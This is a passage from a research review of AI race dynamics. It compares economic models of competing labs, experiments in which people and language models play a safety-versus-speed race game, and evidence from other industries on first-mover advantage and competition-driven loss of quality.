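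In one numerical example from the middle range, two level firms would each earn 16% more by pacing together than by racing together. But a leader that slows down against a rival set on racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small, but it is enough to make a profit-maximizing leader race against such a rival.

Even when pacing is possible, a follower races until it catches up. Risk depends only on the more capable firm, so until then the follower's progress increases its profit without adding danger. A leader slightly above the threshold may pause while the follower and safety research catch up, after which both firms pace. If the leader is far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth by pausing and its existing model would remain dangerous until safety research caught up.

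This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues predict. In their model, the leader takes the most risk when a rival draws level, whereas in this one drawing level allows both firms to slow down. The predictions differ because firms in this model can respond to each other, so each can threaten to resume racing if its rival does. That threat is impossible when every firm chooses only once, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

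The model is less useful for judging how much money matters, because it gives both firms the same top speed. A follower can catch up only if the leader slows down. In practice, a late entrant with much more compute might be able to overtake a leader that kept racing. A leader that expected this would have less of a lead to protect, but it might also have less reason to think that waiting would lead to a stable agreement. The model doesn't show which of these effects matters more.

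Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can pull ahead before its rival notices. If the threshold moves at half of full speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. With the earlier numbers, a discount rate of 20% and a hazard of 6% a year, pacing can be sustained only if models stay hidden for no more than about five months. If the hazard is 10% a year, the limit is a little over two years.

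Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms might benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases risk, but the teams in their model could use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Information is more useful to firms that have agreed to slow down, because they need to check that nobody is cheating. Without an agreement, it might still do harm if a leader learns only that its rival is close.

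### Whether danger makes firms slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms stop racing if the danger is great enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the probability of catastrophe does not affect firms' choice of when to deploy. A catastrophe would affect every competitor, so its probability enters all their payoffs in the same way and cancels out of that choice.

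For example, suppose deploying first is worth 100 and deploying second is worth 60, but there is a probability *p* that a catastrophe wipes out both firms. A firm compares 100(1 − *p*) with 60(1 − *p*), so it prefers to go first whether *p* is 1% or 90%.

The main difference between the example and Fudenberg and Koh's model is whether one firm's restraint can lower the risk. In the example, another firm deploys anyway, and the danger is the same whichever firm it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger for a while, because no other firm has an AI system as capable. This suggests that a firm with a clear lead has more reason to be careful than one of several firms at the same level, at least if the firms can't make an agreement. Once a late entrant catches up, the old leader can no longer lower the risk alone.

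*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also cites Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it. If firms behave the same way, greater danger would weaken their incentive to pace, because that incentive depends on valuing the future.

### How large the effects could be

The models so far show the direction of an effect more than its size. Gan puts numbers on a race between three identical labs, from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each later stage.

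When the labs race, they spend half of their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes their joint payoff is almost a pause, with 0.06% of compute going to capability research. Under it, they finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the chance is 47%.

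The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusts the value of a head start so that racing labs choose to spend half of their compute on capability research. The 69 months and the 6% follow from these assumptions, so the calculation shows how a given danger depends on the labs' incentives, not how dangerous the real race is.

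A lab gains 0.25% for each month it arrives earlier because it prefers to have money sooner, and about 2.5% because it is more likely to win the commercial prize. It will accept another month's delay only if its own delay lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0275, the sum of these gains. Each of the three labs produces a third of the hazard, so the race stops speeding up only where a month's delay by all three would lower the hazard by three times that amount, or about 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, this would lower it to about 73%.

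A rule that applies to all the labs changes this calculation because one of them still gets the prize. Only the 0.25% remains, so the labs would accept a month's delay in return for cutting the chance of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The chance of catastrophe would be 12% if the prize stopped depending on speed but each lab still ignored the risk it created for others, and 33% if each lab took full account of that risk but still competed for the prize. So both forces raise the risk, and they reinforce each other. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the prize explains somewhat less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed.

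In Gan's model, adding a lab raises the risk most when there are few labs. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. With four labs, each spends all the compute it can on capability research, so a fifth adds little risk. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan gives each new lab its own compute instead of dividing up a fixed pool. The baseline also assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the hazard if every lab keeps the same research share, so the increase comes entirely from incentives.

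A head start is valuable in this model but not decisive. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and each rival has about 22%. Those odds are easily high enough to keep a rich follower in the race, whereas in the simplest patent-race models even a week's lead could make the follower quit.

One lab's restraint doesn't achieve much. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. A promise to go slowly is therefore less effective in this model than in the UChicago Harris account.

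In Gan's model, more safety research also helps less than one might expect. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance would fall to 63% if research shares stayed the same, but the labs race harder, so it falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favors pacing, because in their model it makes the slower path more profitable, whereas in Gan's it makes extra speed less dangerous. Both effects seem plausible, so safety breakthroughs may not slow the race.

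The calibration also fails if the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, because no value for the head start then makes labs choose the 50% research share. Gan sets safety spending rather than letting the labs choose it, so the model is better evidence about delay than about how many safety researchers a company would hire.

### Letting a rival make the mistakes

When risk is shared, a follower has little reason to wait, since it would suffer from the leader's disaster anyway. It has much more reason to wait if the leader's failure harms only the leader, because it can then profit from that failure. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, if a follower could safely collect the whole prize after the leader failed, it would get *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*) by holding back. The leader could then choose a safety level up to (1 + *D*)/(1 + *e*) without prompting the follower to overtake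 it. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead *D* of 0.05, this limit is 0.7 instead of 0.1.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a related case in which a firm can learn from its rival's release. Two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release its product immediately, or test it privately and decide in a second period whether to release it. An unsafe product causes harm once released, and its maker pays part of the cost. The maker can then withdraw it to stop further harm.

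The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its product is safe. Suppose each product has a 30% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1 per period as a monopoly, and an unsafe one costs its maker 2.5. An immediate release then has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05. If private tests are perfect, the firms would earn more in total by waiting.

Competition can still make both release early. Choi and colleagues give the gain from getting in first as *δ*(1 − *λ*)(1 − *λ* + *ρλ*)(*k* − ½). Here *λ* is the chance that a product is unsafe, *ρ* the correlation between the two products' risks, *k* the market share that an early firm keeps, and *δ* the weight on the second period. With *ρ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 1, the outcome depends on *k*:

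- If an early firm keeps 54% of the market, the gain is about 0.024, and both firms wait.
- At 56%, the gain is about 0.036. Both firms wait if each expects the other to wait, but both release early if each expects the other to. The early release is less costly when they share the market, because they also share the expected loss.
- At 60%, the gain is about 0.06. Each firm releases early whatever the other does.

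Choi and colleagues call the last two outcomes a race to the bottom when both firms release early. In the 56% case, "fear of missing out" drives the race. This race is more likely when the products are more similar, because they are then more often safe at the same time, and each firm wants to release first in case its rival's product is safe.

Similarity has the opposite effect when tests are poor. Suppose the two products share exactly the same risk, tests catch only 80% of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps just 52% of the market. One firm then releases early and the other waits. If the release goes badly, the waiting firm learns that its own product is unsafe too, without having released it. Sometimes neither firm wants to go first, although their combined earnings would be higher if they released and learned from the result.

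A late entrant that copies the leader's methods could therefore be either hasty or cautious. It has more reason to wait the more easily customers switch and the more problems private testing misses. AI companies learn about many problems only after release, so the case for waiting seems realistic for chatbots that give bad advice or coding tools that delete files. It doesn't apply to an irreversible disaster.

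Waiting can also help because it gives actors time to learn. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that includes this effect in a race to deploy a risky technology.

### What the models imply about a wealthy late entrant

None of these papers directly models a follower that has less experience but more compute than the leader and can choose how careful to be. Fudenberg and Koh, Gan, and Choi and colleagues all study firms with equal resources. Armstrong and colleagues let capabilities differ, but not how fast those capabilities grow. Applying the models to Meta or xAI therefore takes some extrapolation.

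The models' results fairly consistently show that one more serious competitor is bad for safety when firms act once and can't coordinate. The results differ most on what happens when the entrant gets close to the leader. That depends on whether firms can see and respond to each other's moves, whether the danger is high enough for them to prefer a joint slowdown, and whether a follower can learn from the leader's failures before suffering from them.

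| Model | Main assumptions | What money can do | Prediction for a wealthy late entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One decision; shared risk; a team can trade safety for speed | Nothing directly; it could stand behind higher capability | Safety falls as the entrant draws level and recovers if it pulls ahead |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms split limited resources between speed and safety; shared risk | Always speeds up arrival; improves safety only when there are few firms | The extra competitor raises risk; its extra money may raise or lower it |
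| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms respond to each other; equal top speeds; risk depends on the more capable firm | Nothing, because neither firm can outrun the other | The entrant races to catch up; the leader may wait, and then both may pace |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | A catastrophe reduces every firm's payoff in the same way | Not part of the argument about risk | Greater danger doesn't persuade either firm to deploy later |
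| Gan | Identical labs, each with its own compute; fixed safety share | Pays for a new lab without shrinking the others | As a fourth lab, it raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81% |
| Choi and colleagues | Two release dates; an unsafe product harms its maker, which can withdraw it | Nothing directly; it could help a firm afford to wait | It releases early if a head start is valuable, or waits to learn if tests are poor |

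## Experiments in which people and language models play a race

Researchers can test predictions about racing by paying people to race each other under fixed rules. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the test that comes closest to an AI race with a safety choice, but their evidence does not fully support their title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

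### The rules and a sample race

Two strangers, recruited online, each play a company. In each round, both choose at the same time between Safe, which moves their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player who has gone further at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

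In each round, players also earn 1 point each if both play Safe and 2 each if both play Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Playing Unsafe therefore always earns more in a round, but at the end the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser faces no such risk, and doesn't get the prize if the winner has a setback.

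Here is a made-up race with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | 7.5 | 7 |

A wins by half a step. Because it played Unsafe in half of the rounds, it has a 30% chance of a setback, which would leave it with nothing. Otherwise it keeps 109.4 points (about £2.19). B is certain to keep its 7.6 points (about 15p).

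The prize is so much larger than the other earnings that a little Unsafe play is tempting at any risk level. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe move in a nine-round race turns a tie into a win, which doubles the player's prize. Even in the riskiest group, that move brings only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who expects to lose anyway gives up nothing by playing Unsafe.

### What people did

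Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

The researchers publicly registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people played it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices in the race. They measured these attitudes by having each person choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The gamble people chose did not predict how they played.

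The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and people in it played Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. The difference is barely significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in a regression that controls for past moves, age, sex and nationality. They also ran the groups one after another, and 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, against 23% in the 60% group.

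After their planned tests, Fernández Domingos and Han examined how each choice depended on earlier events in the race. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In a simple version of their regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

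The finding in the title, about falling behind, is much weaker. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on being ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each extra step of lead cuts the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. When the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

The coefficient of −0.296 on a player's lead applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, because the regression includes interaction terms that let the effect of position depend on the players' last moves. The interaction between a player's lead and its own last Unsafe move is +0.466. For a player who has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the effect of an extra step is −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170, so being further ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. If both have just played Unsafe, the sum is about +0.2. A simpler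 regression without interactions also has a small positive coefficient, though it isn't significant at the 5% level.

These analyses are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose them after seeing some of the data, which makes chance patterns easier to find. The full regression has seven terms for past moves and position. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05, so a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence.

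The evidence for copying is stronger, with p = 0.002 in the same regression. The strangers also had little reason to behave alike unless they were influencing each other. But in the type of model the researchers registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, copying and position both narrowly miss significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064). Copying is probably real, but the effect of falling behind is best treated as a hypothesis to test in the next experiment.

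Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger in this experiment, but every player had a rival and the prize never changed. Their results therefore can't show that competition makes people less careful.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models, most of them small and cheap, play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models and was 56% for humans.

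GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but people varied far more than most of the models. When the researchers grouped similar openings, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two. The models also differed widely in how they responded to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk level and 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at every level.

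The wording of the instructions often affected the models' play more than the race did. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive liked or disliked risk. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

They also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models.

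| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. But this result is a poor test of the predictions about extra competitors, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt. Each combination of model, risk level and number of companies had only ten races.

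In these larger races, whether GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind depended on how the executive was described. With no description, it played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which seems to fit the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. With the boldest descriptions, it played Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading or tied. Pham and colleagues point out that a company that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be in front, because Unsafe moves are faster. The same problem affects the human data, since nobody assigned people to be ahead or behind.

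It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model outside the group of seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better. Even so, these results are weak evidence about companies run by people. They would matter more if companies left such decisions to AI agents, and then the wording of the agents' instructions could matter a great deal.

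### Starting behind

Players in these games all start level. Some patent-race experiments do give one player a head start, although they leave out safety.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people run ten races each. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize worth five Canadian dollars. In each round a player could buy zero, one or two points, and two points cost four times as much as one. In eight of the ten races, one player started two or four points ahead.

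People who fall behind do become discouraged, but later than theory predicts. In theory, a follower two points behind should quit immediately, but followers in that position bought the maximum 61% of the time and nothing only 21% of the time. At four points behind, they bought nothing 53% of the time, and those five or more behind nearly always gave up.

Players who kept racing from behind rarely won. Those who started ahead won about 95% of their races. The rules explain much of this. Neither player could buy more than two points a round, so a follower could never catch a leader that kept buying two. A richer follower that could buy three would erase a two-point lead in two rounds.

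Kassab and Xie also included spillovers, which gave each player a free extra point if both invested in a round. Players invested more after receiving one, and the increase was largest among followers. This doesn't establish that leaked knowledge keeps late entrants in the race, because only players who had just invested could get the free point, and the increase may partly reflect their existing determination to invest.

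In David Zizzo's 2002 experiment, which tested the Harris and Vickers model mentioned earlier, the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap between players widened. Players who were tied invested more as they approached the finish.

Whether a follower tries to catch up may depend on what it would earn by drawing level. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* with 86 people, mostly students in Zurich. The leader in each pair earned a monopoly profit. Level players shared that profit in one version of the game and earned nothing in the other version, which represents fierce price competition. A computer randomly chose whether each pair started level or one step apart, so the experiment can show cause and effect.

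Fierce competition made players who were tied with their rivals invest about 30% more in research. It made followers invest 42% less when the game had an 80% chance of ending after each round, but only 20% less when that chance was 10%. A follower that expects to compete for a long time has more reason to catch up, even if doing so puts it in an unprofitable market, because it might later pull ahead.

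There is less evidence on whether rivals would slow down together. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to do research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This partly supports Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that pacing becomes possible once a follower draws level. It also suggests that an agreement to slow down would be weakest when the most dangerous systems were close to being built, at least if the firms believed there was a finish line.

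### Role-played races with experts

A game with two buttons leaves out most of the choices a company has. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort and takes up to two other actions that it makes up, such as proposing a treaty or spying on a rival. A facilitator then decides what happens.

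Most of the 43 sessions had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and four sessions were for groups from AI companies.

The company teams generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to the government teams but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. Teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time, and stealing a rival's models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Agreements to slow down usually needed a government to step in, and deception was common even then.

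These are the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they don't count how often each pattern occurred. During play, they also decided how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. Every session was set up as a race, so the study has no sessions without a race for comparison. Many of the players already worried about AI risk and may have acted out the story they expected.

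The sessions are still useful for showing what to look for, such as a company that praises safety in public while neglecting it internally. That behavior could not appear in the two-button game, where each player sees every move its rival makes.

### An experiment on late entry

None of these experiments includes a rich player who arrives late. People's tendencies to copy a rival's risky choices and to keep fighting when slightly behind seem the results most likely to carry over to companies, though the size of these effects probably doesn't. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could earn at most £7, while a company stands to gain or lose billions and also answers to a board, regulators and courts. The setback in that experiment also harmed only the winner. If the risk were shared, a losing player's Unsafe moves could harm that player too, but it would get only part of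 the benefit of its own caution.

A direct test could start with two equal players and let a third join after four rounds. In each round, every player would divide a budget between speed and safety. If quadrupling spending on speed doubled a player's pace, as Gan assumes for AI research, an entrant with four times the budget could catch up in round eight. The race could end at random between rounds six and fourteen, so the entrant would only sometimes have time to overtake.

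The researchers would assign groups at random to one of three versions: no entrant, an entrant with the same budget as the others, or an entrant with four times as much. Comparing the first two would show the effect of one more competitor, and comparing the last two would show the effect of its wealth. In half the groups, a disaster would ruin only the player that caused it, and in the other half it would ruin everyone. The main result would be how much of their budgets the two original players spent on safety. Telling some groups in advance that a rich rival was coming would also be useful, since the early leaders might cut corners before it arrived.

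This would not be expensive. If the average safety share varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop would require about 63 groups in each of the six conditions, or roughly 1,000 people in total. Paying them £7 each would cost about £7,000.

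## Other industries: how often pioneers kept their lead, and what racing did to quality

Laboratory races last minutes, and the players risk a few pounds. Business researchers have tracked real pioneers over decades, although they mostly recorded who sold the most rather than who had the best technology. Economists have also studied whether competition makes organizations careless.

### Why being first can help or hurt

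Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, brought together the reasons why a pioneer might keep its lead or lose it. They named three main sources of advantage:

- An early firm can learn to produce more cheaply than its rivals, or patent what it finds. DuPont did this with titanium dioxide, a white pigment.
- It can take scarce assets before anyone else arrives. Walmart opened in small Southern towns that had room for only one big discount store.
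- Its customers may find it expensive to leave. A company that keeps its records in one supplier's software has to convert its files and retrain its staff if it switches.

The disadvantages of going first are the advantages of coming later:

- A late entrant can use what the pioneer paid to find out. The electronics maker Matsushita usually let Sony innovate and then relied on its own skill in manufacturing and marketing.
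- It can wait until the uncertainty clears. MITS sold its first personal computer in 1975 as a kit for hobbyists, and by the time IBM entered in 1981 it was much clearer that offices would buy them.
- A new technology can open another way in. 3M's early copying machines needed special heat-sensitive paper, while the Xerox machine of 1959 copied onto ordinary paper.
- The pioneer may be slow to change. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, but Kodak was earning its money from film.

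All seven can operate in the same market, so the list can't settle how often pioneers win. For that, somebody has to count.

### What happened to the pioneers

Studies in the 1980s made pioneering look very attractive. Many of them used PIMS, a database in which companies described their own business units. The self-described pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and almost half of them led their markets.

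Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these figures overstated pioneers' success. Surveys miss pioneers that have gone out of business, and the survivors may exaggerate their own role. In PIMS, 52% of the businesses called themselves pioneers, sometimes including several competitors in the same market. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes the early samples as full of followers that had entered after the real leader failed.

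Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books to see what people wrote at the time. In the 1960s, for example, *Financial World* praised Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising that ran the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. Most readers today would guess that this description referred to McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis traced 36 product categories in full. Seventeen were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from a list of brands that had led for decades, and seven had firms famous as pioneers, such as Xerox and Polaroid. The last two groups should have favored pioneers. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling the product under its original brand name. They also tracked the early leader, the firm that sold the most while the market was first growing quickly.

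| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share, counting failures as zero | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |
| Average entry date | First | 13 years after the pioneer |

The firms that led their categories at the time of the study had entered an average of 20 years after the pioneer. In categories that began after the Second World War, the average gap was 11 years, and the median pioneer led for only five years.

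About half of the difference from the earlier surveys comes from counting failed firms. Seventeen of the 36 pioneers had failed. The 19 survivors had an average market share of 19%, but the average across all 36 was 10%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from earlier surveys naming the wrong pioneer. One database listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

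These figures don't show that entering late is better. Golder and Tellis examined about 500 brands in 50 categories, including 14 older categories that they could trace only in part. With about ten brands per category, a brand picked at random would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of being the leader, so the pioneers' 11% is about average. If there were also many late entrants that nobody remembers, it is better than average. The early leaders' record also looks better than it should, because a firm counted as an early leader only if it was already winning.

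OpenAI looks more like an early leader than a pioneer, because Google developed much of the underlying technology and other firms sold chatbots before ChatGPT. If AI resembles markets such as those for microwave ovens and diapers, OpenAI's chance of still leading decades from now would be about even, compared with one in nine for a pioneer.

In 12 of the 16 postwar categories, the eventual leader entered at least nine years after the pioneer. ChatGPT is only four years old. AI is moving much faster than microwave ovens did, but it may still be too early to assume that one of today's front-runners will end up leading the market.

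### Fast-moving markets and rich second movers

Suarez and Lanzolla argued in *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005) that a pioneer's prospects depend on how quickly the technology and the market change.

| | Market grows slowly | Market grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Technology changes slowly | A lasting advantage is very likely (vacuum cleaners) | A lasting advantage is likely if the firm has enough resources to serve the growing market (sewing machines) |
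| Technology changes quickly | A lasting advantage is unlikely (digital cameras) | A brief advantage is likely but a lasting one is very unlikely (personal computers) |

A pioneer has time to improve its product and build its brand when technology changes slowly. If it changes quickly, newcomers can start with the latest technology while the pioneer is still trying to recover what it spent on the older one.

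Some evidence supports the technology half of this argument. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods such as appliances, but only 28% did in goods such as soap and soft drinks. They attributed the difference to faster technological change in durables. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which covered 36 product categories, similarly found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants gained the most from newer technology. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared mostly about quality, and better where customers cared about variety.

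AI belongs in the bottom right of the table. Its technology and market are changing about as fast as any on record, and customers care a great deal about quality. Under this framework, ChatGPT's early dominance should have been large but brief.

Markides and Geroski went further in *Fast Second* (2005), advising big companies not to pioneer at all. They argued that small firms are good at exploring a new market and large ones at producing and selling on a huge scale, so a large firm should wait until the market is about to settle on a standard design and then move in fast. Procter & Gamble entered disposable diapers with Pampers 11 years after the first brand, Chux, and came to dominate the business.

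But it is easy to pick out successes like this in hindsight, and other late entrants with plenty of money have failed. Microsoft launched its Zune music player in 2006, five years after Apple's iPod, and later dropped it. Google opened its social network Google+ seven years after Facebook began, and closed it to consumers in 2019.

Golder and Tellis conclude that firms unwilling or unable to commit enough resources lost to firms that did. This conclusion has the same problem, because after a pioneer has lost, someone can always say that it should have spent more. A fair test would list every rich company that entered late and count how many won.

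There may also be a best time for a late entrant to enter. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) mention a study of French industrial markets in which the third and fourth entrants had higher market shares than earlier or later ones. The study used a convenience sample, so this is only weak evidence.

### Rushed science

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and compete to publish each one first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to test whether racing lowers quality. The field suits this test because researchers worldwide deposit their results in one archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures such as how well it fits the experimental data.

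Hill and Stein studied 20,434 newly solved protein structures. They used facts available beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on the more promising proteins. Scientists finished work on these proteins, which typically took 1.8 years, about two and a half months sooner, and the results were 0.7 standard deviations worse. Among projects led by the same senior researcher, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation.

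Adjusting for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduces the effect by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary labs with the structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many different proteins as possible. These teams publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have much less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as predicted citations rose, but less steeply. The extra fall among ordinary labs was 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein treat as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition.

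They then ran a survey experiment. Some of the 309 structural biologists who replied read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and others read that probably nobody was. The first group planned to spend 11 months on the project and the second group 17. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. So the scientists said they would hurry a lot under competition but skip few checks, though they may have been reluctant to admit they would skip more.

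The reward for winning these races is modest. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations. If a
 difference of that size is enough to make scientists rush, AI companies might rush even when they all expect the market to have room for several winners.

Most of the damage to the science was temporary, because later teams usually produced a better structure. But doing so normally takes a completely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these replacements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

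### Lenient car inspections

New York State licenses private garages to carry out the emissions tests it requires for cars. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price. A driver who fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year, and the garage may also lose valuable repair work.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars fail, so with each additional rival, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passes instead. The effect remained after adjusting for neighborhood and the car's age, mileage and model. The first rival raised the pass rate roughly three times as much as the average rival did, which resembles Gan's result that an extra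 AI lab adds the most risk when there are few labs.

Areas with many garages might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby.

A rule change provided further evidence. After a mechanic cleared the computer's fault codes, a car from model year 2000 or earlier could still pass the test with two of the computer's self-checks incomplete. Newer cars were allowed only one, which made it much harder to hide faults this way. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones, for which garages had the same rivals but fewer chances to cheat.

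Bennett and colleagues also report that new garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones. Their description of entrants as leading the race to the bottom seems a little too strong, though. With no rivals nearby, new garages had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than established ones. By the study's estimates, a new garage becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five rivals nearby, and the average test took place at a garage with fewer than two.

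### Safer hospitals

Competition made English hospitals safer. Before 2006, doctors generally sent patients to a local hospital, and public agencies negotiated prices with hospitals. The government then fixed the price for each type of treatment, gave patients a choice of five hospitals and published information such as waiting times. A hospital that attracted more patients received more money.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared about 160 hospitals before and after this reform. The reform made big-city hospitals compete with their neighbors but changed little for isolated ones. Comparing the change in the two groups removes fixed differences between them, such as those between city and rural patients. Before the reform, heart-attack patients were more likely to die in areas where several hospitals were close together, but afterwards they were less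 likely to die there.

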